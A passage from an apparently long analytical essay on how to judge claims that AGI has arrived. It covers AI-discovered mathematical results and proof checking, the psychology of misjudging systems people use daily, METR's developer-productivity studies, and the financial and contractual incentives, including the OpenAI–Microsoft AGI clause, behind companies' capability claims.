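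They can't check in the same way how the model found it, because OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Alon and colleagues say the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation with the help of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) offers some indirect support. It reports that a different system, built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and given the same problem without internet access, independently arrived at the central design of OpenAI's solution after 15 rounds of exploration. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, which may have helped them decide how long to persist, but the experiment makes it easier to believe that a model could find the idea.

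In October, OpenAI's model disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has n variables that can each be true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to decide whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis, from 1999, was that the time must always grow at least as fast as some fixed number above 1 raised to the power n, such as 1.1ⁿ. The model found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

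OpenAI released the proof with a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal Claude models discovered the result, which also has a computer-checked proof.

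The result has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm behind OpenAI's main theorem tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store. The result is important to mathematics because hundreds of earlier results relied on the hypothesis, but it shows that a claim can be true, astonishing and certified without changing anything outside its own field.

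The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two.

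About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for checking proofs by computer, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use such code. The three withdrawn papers had no such code. This is what one would hope to see, since computer checking catches sign errors that human readers miss.

### Why a proof needs no trust

A proof is a chain of steps, each of which follows by fixed rules from earlier steps or agreed starting points. Anyone who checks every step can ignore who wrote it. But no mathematician can personally check every result they use, so they rely on each other, which Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". Lean, a computer language for proofs, reduces this problem. The author writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. People can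 also export a proof and check it independently (De Moura, *Lean*, 2026), which matters because the kernel can have bugs. Lean's developers had to explain one in August 2026.

Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem that the paper claims to prove. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. If someone translates this into Lean and forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0, the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will accept the false statement as well-formed, although it will reject any attempted proof.

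Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that Lean had verified all 290 main theorems, but a journalist who wrote that would be wrong.

Checking can also take a lot of computing resources. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician who wrote Xena's post ran out of computer memory trying to compile it. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The check was still worth having, but for a while it depended on help from the company whose work he was checking.

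The claim "AGI is here" has no such certificate, partly because people don't agree on what it means. Small differences in a statement can change whether it is true. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is false if zero is allowed as a value. Similarly, whether AGI is here can depend on whether the term means matching the median adult or doing most economically valuable work.

Even with a fixed definition, the claim would cover an enormous range of tasks, most of which nobody has tried. Mathematicians can prove something about infinitely many numbers in a few pages because it follows from axioms, but there are no axioms for deducing how a model will behave next week in a hospital or a law office. Testers can only sample its behaviour, so the best available evidence is more like CASP results than a proof checked in Lean. Anyone can read a published proof, but testing an unreleased model requires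 access to it.

The 2026 theorems are strong evidence that AI can do original mathematics. They also carry some weight in the wider argument about transformative AI, because mathematics was expected to be hard for AI, but they don't prove that AGI has arrived. Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given, though few human mathematicians would solve even one.

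### The price of disbelief

Bill Gasarch and Lance Fortnow, the computer scientists who write the Computational Complexity blog, have been unusually frank about underestimating AI. In May 2026 Gasarch suggested that the unit distance result might be a rare event, a "perfect storm". On 1 September he said he would write about AI and mathematics once AI had solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, and he and Fortnow agreed that this might take a while. A week later OpenAI announced a solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, Gasarch (2026) concedes that his "perfect storm" suggestion "did not age well". In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) looks back at a 2022 article in which he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details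 of his proofs and failed to imagine that it would find the proofs itself within five years.

Their mistakes did little harm, but other doubters' mistakes have done more. The US War Department turned the Wrights away in 1905 and didn't sign a contract with them until February 1908, so it lost about three years.

Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022) that researchers also do harm when they understate what AI can do. One of his examples was a well-known 2017 experiment in which misleading sentences added to a passage cut the average score of 16 reading-comprehension systems from 75% to 36%. The experiment was sound, but people kept citing it as evidence about current systems after newer ones had become much better at the task. Bowman worried that understating AI's abilities would damage researchers' credibility and leave society less prepared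 for the effects of more capable AI.

Bowman later joined Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in people taking AI seriously, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest, because anyone can easily check whether a cited failure comes from a current model. Checking is more urgent now, since a test result from 2025 may describe a system several generations old. But Bowman was asking for accuracy, so his argument applies equally to false claims that AGI has arrived and outdated claims that it can't arrive.

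Preparing for an AI capability can make sense even if the insider who claims it exists is probably wrong. Suppose that preparing costs $1 million and being caught unprepared would cost $20 million. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance that the capability exists is above 5%. The listener from the earlier example, whose estimate rose from 10% to 18% on an insider's word, should therefore prepare. If preparing costs $10 million, the chance has to exceed 50%, and the same listener should wait for better evidence. Acting on a false claim can also waste money, as the state of Utah's $4.5 million for cold fusion shows.

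### What the cases can't tell us

The share of famous claims that proved true is worthless as a base rate. Historians of science choose cases because they are surprising or instructive, and anyone could reach almost any percentage by adding a few more. Histories leave out routine correct predictions, such as an insider saying that next year's model will be somewhat better. The count would also exclude the Chicago reactor, because nobody made a public claim about it.

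Hand-picked cases are better at exposing bad rules of thumb. "Distrust people who hide their methods to protect patents" works for cold fusion but fails for the Wrights. "Trust the person with the distinguished record" would have favoured Blondlot over the Wrights, who made bicycles. How claimants treat sceptics is a more promising sign. The Wrights gave sceptics the names of witnesses they could write to, whereas a lawyer for Pons and Fleischmann threatened a critic with a lawsuit. That difference might well be informative, but two cases can't show how informative.

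A real base rate requires a list of claims drawn up before anyone knew which were true. CASP comes close, because its records include every team that entered and failed. OpenAI's October release also helps. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. When OpenAI published ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

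The error rate is harder to estimate. OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts (0.4%) within a day, and Xena still counted only three about five weeks later. This is a minimum, because experts had not yet checked every paper. In the Erdős episode a year earlier, all ten solutions that OpenAI staff announced as new were already known. So even for one laboratory and one subject, the rate can change enormously when the models improve and the company checks its results more carefully.

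None of these rates applies directly to declarations of AGI, because most declarations since 2023 were too vague to judge true or false.

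## Can people judge the capability of a system they use every day?

Insiders often base their claims about AI on experience. They have used the models all day for months, and most of their critics haven't. That experience should count as some evidence, but people can work closely with a system for years and still badly misjudge what it can do. Psychologists have learned a fair amount about how this happens.

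### Wanting a particular answer

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed experiments on people who had a reason to prefer one conclusion to another. Kunda argued that they search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided. They give up the conclusion if they can't find a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer.

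In one of Kunda's own experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, and women showed it only when the article described the risks as serious. If the heavy consumers had been sceptical because they knew more about caffeine, the men who consumed a lot of it should have been sceptical too.

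Strong evidence limits the effect. In another experiment, people saw a man get a perfect score in a history quiz and expected to play either with him or against him. Future opponents rated his ability lower than future partners did, but even they rated him above average. Someone who hopes that a new model is brilliant will probably still notice if it fails at everything, but that hope can influence their judgment much more when the results are mixed.

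*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) found that researchers had demonstrated motivated reasoning on topics from gun control to veganism, but hadn't settled what triggers it, how it works, or how to distinguish it from ordinary reasoning by people with different prior beliefs. The last problem also applies to AI. When a researcher is impressed by a new model, it can be hard to tell whether they wanted it to be impressive or had good reasons to expect it to be.

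Hutmacher and colleagues think the best predictor is how closely a belief is tied to a person's identity. That would apply to people who have spent their careers trying to build AGI, and also to a programmer who is proud of a skill that AI may replace, or a professor who has told students for years that language models can't reason.

In 2006 the psychologists Emily Balcetis and David Dunning tested whether wishes also affect what people see. They told students that a computer would assign them either orange juice or an unappetising green drink, depending on whether it showed a letter or a number. The computer then briefly showed a shape that could be read as B or 13. Students tended to report whichever one got them the juice. In some of the paper's five experiments, Balcetis and Dunning used eye tracking and word-recognition tasks to check that students weren't lying to get the better drink.

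Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that many experiments on wishful seeing hadn't separated what people saw from how they judged it afterwards. That distinction hardly matters for AI, because an insider's mistaken judgement misleads outsiders just as much as a mistaken perception would. The figure's ambiguity matters more, because an impression such as "this model really understands my project" also leaves a lot to interpretation.

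Kunda's review also describes a partial remedy. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to have to justify their opinions to others were less prone to some common errors, but only if they were told this before they saw the evidence. A laboratory that wants honest impressions of a new model should therefore ask its staff, before they try it, to write down what would impress them.

### Bright rats and a clever horse

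People can also misjudge a system because of what they expect from it, even if they don't much care about the result. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave twelve psychology students five rats each. They told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that theirs had been bred to be bad at them. There was no relevant difference between the rats. According to *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication*, the students recorded shorter times for the "maze bright" rats.

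Rosenthal and his colleagues got a similar result with a different task, in which students trained rats to press a lever for a reward. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* reports that every group of students with supposedly bright rats got better performance from them than the groups with supposedly dull ones.

The students may have recorded the results wrongly, or they may have handled the "bright" rats with more care, so that those rats actually learned faster. In the second case, their measurements were right and only their explanation was wrong. AI users could easily make the same mistake. Someone who believes a new model is brilliant may write fuller instructions and try again after a failure, and so get better work from it than from an identical model they had dismissed.

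*Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, lists four conditions that make observers more prone to bias: the thing they are observing is poorly defined, it is hard to perceive, judging it is subjective, and they have an interest in the result. At least three of these apply to an AI researcher who is asked whether their company's new model has reached AGI.

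The most instructive case is that of Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin who spent years teaching his horse Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. By 1904 Hans could apparently read, add, identify musical notes and name the day of the week for a given date. Von Osten sincerely believed Hans had these abilities, and so did many educated visitors.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing the horse with numbers printed on cards. Hans got 98% of 42 trials right when the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 when no person present could see the card. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the experimenters knew the answer.

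Hans was watching the questioner. People bent forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. With large blinders on, he got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly couldn't.

Pfungst needed large blinders because von Osten's were too small. In 39 of 108 trials with the small ones, nobody could tell whether the horse, Hans, had peeked, and he got 72% of those right. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which Hans couldn't see. Counted that way, Hans would have got about 53% right without seeing anyone, which looks like strong evidence that he didn't need to see people to answer.

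Von Osten had also run an experiment that looked careful. He thought Hans could hear questions that he asked only in his mind. Hans got 95% wrong in 20 trials where von Osten blocked the supposed sound, for example with ear-muffs, and got every one right in 28 trials where he let it through. But von Osten knew which trials ought to fail and evidently gave the horse different signals. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered, and he did just as well when Pfungst didn't think of the question at all.

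Years of daily contact didn't protect von Osten from misjudging his horse, and neither did running a controlled test, because he was part of the system he was testing. An AI user who already knows the answer can make the same mistake. If they ask "are you sure?" only when the model is wrong, and stop as soon as it is right, they will think it solved the problem alone. Pfungst's solution works here too. Testers can use problems whose answers nobody in the conversation knows, which is one reason AI's solutions to open problems in mathematics are such good evidence.

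Von Osten correctly believed that Hans was exceptional, but he misunderstood why. The horse could read movements too small for people to notice.

### Sixteen developers in early 2025

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, ran the best-known test of whether people can judge how AI affects their own work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), it recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, that took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

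Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

The 19% figure came mostly from the developers' own records of the time they spent on each task. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, with a correlation between forecast and actual times of 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Nobody did the same task twice, so each developer had to compare the time a task took with a guess at how long it would have taken under the other condition.

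Screen recordings suggest why AI might have felt faster. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the AI's output and doing nothing. Some said working with AI took less effort. Easier work may well feel faster even when it takes longer, though Becker and colleagues found the evidence on this point unclear.

The developers were badly wrong, but outside experts who had only read a description of the study were even further off. On average, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

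The slowdown result is out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old, on huge projects that they already knew extremely well. Only 16 developers took part, and the confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The gap between what they believed and what happened is more likely to be relevant today, because better models don't make it easier to estimate how long the work would have taken without them. If developers report a speed-up whether or not they get one, their reports have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

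Other studies have mostly found the same thing. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that positive results were most common when researchers asked people for their perceptions. Objective measurements and statistical tests produced many more neutral and negative results.

But people don't always overestimate. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a study at one company where programmers underestimated how much they had gained from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. So outsiders can't correct self-reports by subtracting a fixed percentage.

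People's satisfaction with a tool also doesn't always match the time they say it saves. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) analysed answers from 2,898 engineers and found that 86% were satisfied with Copilot, although about 60% said it saved them less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied despite reporting savings of only 30 minutes a week, while more than 100 reported saving over two hours but were neutral or dissatisfied.

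### The trial that METR couldn't repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many programmers were using agents, which carry out whole tasks by themselves, and the experiment began to fail. The following February, METR (2026) judged the trial's results unreliable.

The main problem was that developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because the coin flip might make them do those without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

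The tasks and people that dropped out were probably the ones AI helped most, so the remaining data probably understate its effect. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

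The refusals are also evidence. A programmer who turns down paid work on a project of their own choosing, because they would have to do half of it without AI, gives up income, so the refusal is more informative than praise in a survey. However, many developers in the first trial kept using their AI editor even though AI had slowed them down on average. People's choices show that they prefer working with AI, but this may be because it's easier or more pleasant.

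### Three times as fast, up to twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much faster AI let them do their tasks, and how much more valuable their work had become. The median reported speedup was 3 times. For value, METR worded the question in three ways and got medians between 1.4 and 2 times.

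The difference comes from people changing what they do. METR (2026) explains it with a hypothetical software engineer who works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. The engineer still spends half the day on each, so daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

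There are three ways to measure the gain:

- The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, so the engineer is 1.67 times as fast.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI (4 for the documents and 20 for the code), so the engineer is 3 times as fast.
- To measure value, METR assumes that documents and code are worth most in combination, and takes the square root of one number multiplied by the other. Value then rises from about 1.79 to 4, or 2.24 times.

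The gain in value lies between the two measures of speed. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the general model behind this result. The model assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task. The 2025 trial gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, and if that assumption is badly wrong, the order of these three quantities can change.

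When people are asked how much faster AI makes them, they probably think of the tasks they did last week, which gives the largest of the three figures. That figure is especially misleading when AI makes it quick to do something they would never have bothered to do by hand, which METR calls a "Cadillac task". Suppose a researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so by this measure the researcher is 3.9 times as fast. But if the research didn't need a website, the week's work was worth little more than a week's work without AI, and possibly less.

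Tasks that people wouldn't have done without AI seem to be common. In a study of seven of its own staff, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. But when one person reviewed eight pieces of their finished code, they judged that they wouldn't have done three and a half of them without AI. METR therefore treats its estimates as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain.

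Even the survey's more modest figures for value may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others described abilities that METR doubted current agents had. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR suspected the gain was in quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

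METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected for their own optimism. METR leans weakly towards this explanation, but also suggests that its staff may have overcorrected, or that AI may help less with their kind of work. If the first explanation is right, people can learn to make better estimates once they know how wrong such estimates can be.

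Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to its survey, and people with strong opinions about AI were probably more likely to respond. Still, the survey is larger and more careful about value than most earlier surveys, including those inside Anthropic, which have mainly asked about speed.

### What daily users notice

Outsiders would still be wrong to ignore insiders' experience and look only at test scores, because tests mostly cover tasks that a computer can mark. A daily user also finds out whether a model misunderstands vague instructions, forgets a decision made an hour earlier or needs constant supervision.

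METR's latest round of testing shows how much expert judgement can add to test scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of the new tasks was to design an evaluation that METR's researchers would find useful. The researchers read the results and considered none of them useful, even though the models' scores on tasks with checkable answers had kept rising exponentially. In this case, someone who had seen only those scores would have been more impressed than the experienced users were.

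Experts can also be too cautious. On 14 January 2026 a METR researcher published forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. The following month, the researcher admitted in Planned Obsolescence's *i underestimated ai capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative. The researcher worked with some of the hardest tests available and had no obvious reason to play AI down. An outsider who last tried a free chatbot a year ago is likely to underestimate current AI by much more.

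Doubters are capable of motivated reasoning too. Kunda's heavy coffee drinkers were harder to convince because the evidence threatened them, and people whose jobs or reputations depend on AI being overrated may resist a good result for the same reason. But an insider who has seen a model succeed has direct evidence, which an outsider who has already decided that it can't succeed does not have.

Daily users probably judge capability best when they notice that a model can now do something it couldn't do before. Greg Brockman's engineer, who failed with one version and succeeded with the next, didn't need to estimate anything, because the job was the same both times and the engineer could see whether the code worked. Even then, it helps to know whether the engineer gave both versions the same instructions and number of attempts.

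People are much less reliable about the size of a change. The developers studied in 2025 were wrong even about its direction. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, compared with working without it. If they exaggerated by the same proportion both times, the increase is real even though both figures are too high. But they gave both answers in one sitting, so they may have based the first more on their belief that AI has improved than on their memory of how work went a year earlier. METR would like to avoid this problem by surveying the same people repeatedly over several years.

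Users also often can't see what caused a change, or all of its downsides. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. Individual developers kept their gains, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A programmer who finishes early may not know that a colleague spent longer reviewing the code.

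More access doesn't automatically solve this. When METR's staff assessed the pace of research inside Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain.

METR recommends that AI companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the employees who do the work, because managers and researchers are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI tools pays off and might give less biased answers. That seems sensible, though a manager who has just approved a large AI budget will also hope to find that the money was well spent.

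## What do speakers gain or lose by saying a threshold has been crossed?

A company selling its shares has far more at stake in the answer than a manager who hopes an AI budget was well spent. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it joined the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion before falling back to about $95. At the offer price Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion, so anything that made investors value it 1% more highly added about $14 billion.

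OpenAI is preparing to follow with its own IPO. It was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Greg Brockman said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

### Reasons to say yes

Investors pay for expected profits, and a company whose AI could do most paid work, or speed up its own development, might expect enormous ones. Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, made that connection openly in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a pitch about customers, costs and growth published five days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. She reported that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every workday of human labour, and that people still set the priorities and judge the results. The figure may well be accurate, but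 OpenAI had a commercial reason to publish it and would have had much less reason to publish a disappointing one.

Employees also have a financial stake. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A single post by a researcher is unlikely to move such a valuation, but most of the people who post have savings that depend on it. Shares also help companies recruit. Martin Cid Magazine points out that a listing gave Anthropic publicly traded stock to pay researchers with, and researchers are scarce. Many of them presumably also want to work where AGI seems closest, so rival laboratories have a reason to sound at least as advanced as each other.

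A government that believes AGI is near will listen more closely to the people building it, and may give them faster permits for data centres or a bigger say in the rules.

### Reasons to say no, or not yet

A company that formally finds a threshold has been crossed may have to stop development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the critical level for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that OpenAI could produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. The company said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Sam Altman's remark on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" did not commit OpenAI to a halt.

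Astra's "critical" cybersecurity rating slowed its release. At the launch, according to Axios, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Unlike the rating, his belief had no effect on how the company handled the model.

Laboratories write these policies themselves, so they can also weaken what a policy requires of them once they cross a threshold. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's account, describes how Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with goals it would publish and grade itself against. A laboratory that no longer has to stop can more easily admit that it has reached a threshold, so its findings may become more honest. But outsiders then learn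 less from each admission about how serious the laboratory thinks the danger is.

Existing regulation mostly doesn't depend on what a company calls its model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, also relies on computing power. A company can't escape either law by denying that it has AGI, but it might hope to avoid stricter laws. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for such laws, thinks a company that dismisses the term AGI can avoid regulation while building more powerful models, according to a Fortune report cited by the newsletter enlightenedspectator.

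Liability and public opinion also give companies reasons to be cautious. If a company writes down that its model is dangerous and the model later causes harm, a victim's lawyers can use the document to show that the company knew. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler thought Brockman's announcement would do nothing to calm a growing backlash against AI.

Speakers may often profit most by saying that a threshold is close. Investors buy shares for future profits, so this claim can excite them nearly as much as a claim that the threshold has been crossed, and it triggers no safeguards.

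### The contract that depended on AGI

For nearly seven years, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would have had definite legal consequences. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) starts with Microsoft's investment in July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". By 2023 OpenAI said that the six members of its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system.

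The clause was originally meant to keep a very powerful technology out of commercial use, according to The Decoder. But it also gave OpenAI leverage over Microsoft, its biggest investor, because OpenAI alone could decide that the threshold had been crossed. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would do so prematurely.

An undisclosed agreement of 2023 made this harder. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* notes that this could have taken many years, because OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Profit is an odd way to define intelligence, and the definition wasn't fully objective either, because the two companies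 could disagree about whether a system was *able* to generate the money.

Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman thought OpenAI was close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could achieve it. Each held the opinion that suited his company. Both may have been sincere, but someone who knew about the contract could have predicted their opinions without knowing anything about the models.

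On 28 October 2025 the companies announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would now have to verify it. Microsoft took a stake of about 27%, worth some $135 billion, and kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The announcement by OpenAI (2025) shows that three things still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers.
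- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030.
- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.

So OpenAI still had money to gain from a declaration, but it would have had to convince people outside the company.

That arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still ran to 2032 but was no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone.

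"Welcome to the AGI era" came four months later. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use with no downside.

While the AGI clause existed, OpenAI would have gained financially from a valid declaration that it had reached AGI. But it would have had to defend that declaration against Microsoft, whose money and computers it needed, and from October 2025 before a panel. OpenAI never formally declared AGI, which is modest evidence that its leaders didn't think they could prove the claim, although the $100 billion condition may simply have put a valid declaration out of reach.

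OpenAI's leaders were already talking loosely about AGI before April 2026. Altman told Forbes in February that "we basically have built AGI", and then called the remark spiritual. The contract then in force gives one possible reason for the retreat, because a literal declaration would have had legal effects. But OpenAI's models also improved a great deal between February and September, so its leaders might have grown bolder even under the old contract. A handful of remarks isn't enough to separate these explanations. The word did lose value as a signal, because Brockman could make his September announcement without exposing OpenAI's evidence to anyone, while a formal declaration of AGI in January 2026 would have exposed it to experts.

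### How much interests bend findings

The best measurements of how a financial interest affects honest-looking research come from medicine. Goldman's example of cancer drugs came from one small field. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a much larger review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding.

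Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. The 95% confidence interval for conclusions was 1.19 to 1.51, so chance is unlikely to explain that difference. The ratio for side effects was 1.37, but its interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to tell whether the two groups of studies differed.

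Sloppy methods didn't explain the difference. The sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients randomly and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias miss something. For example, companies might compare a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or leave bad results unpublished. They might also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they have good reason to think will work.

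It matters a lot which explanation is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all tested drugs work, and that independent trials reach favourable conclusions for 90% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't. Then 60% of their conclusions are favourable, and a favourable conclusion is three times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't, a likelihood ratio of 3. If sponsored trials reach favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, about 80% of their conclusions are favourable. If this is because sponsors test the same mix of drugs but get favourable conclusions for 70% of the useless ones instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. If it is because they pick better drugs, so that five in six work, the ratio is still 3.

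One of the review's findings suggests at least some bias. Conclusions agreed with the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in unsponsored ones (a ratio of 0.83), and sponsors choosing better drugs wouldn't cause that. This is a reason to trust the data in sponsored research more than the summary, and the same probably applies to AI companies' announcements.

The ratios themselves don't apply to AI. Drug companies have to register many of their trials in advance and submit evidence to regulators, so they may have less room to exaggerate than an executive on a podcast.

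### What the law does about exaggeration

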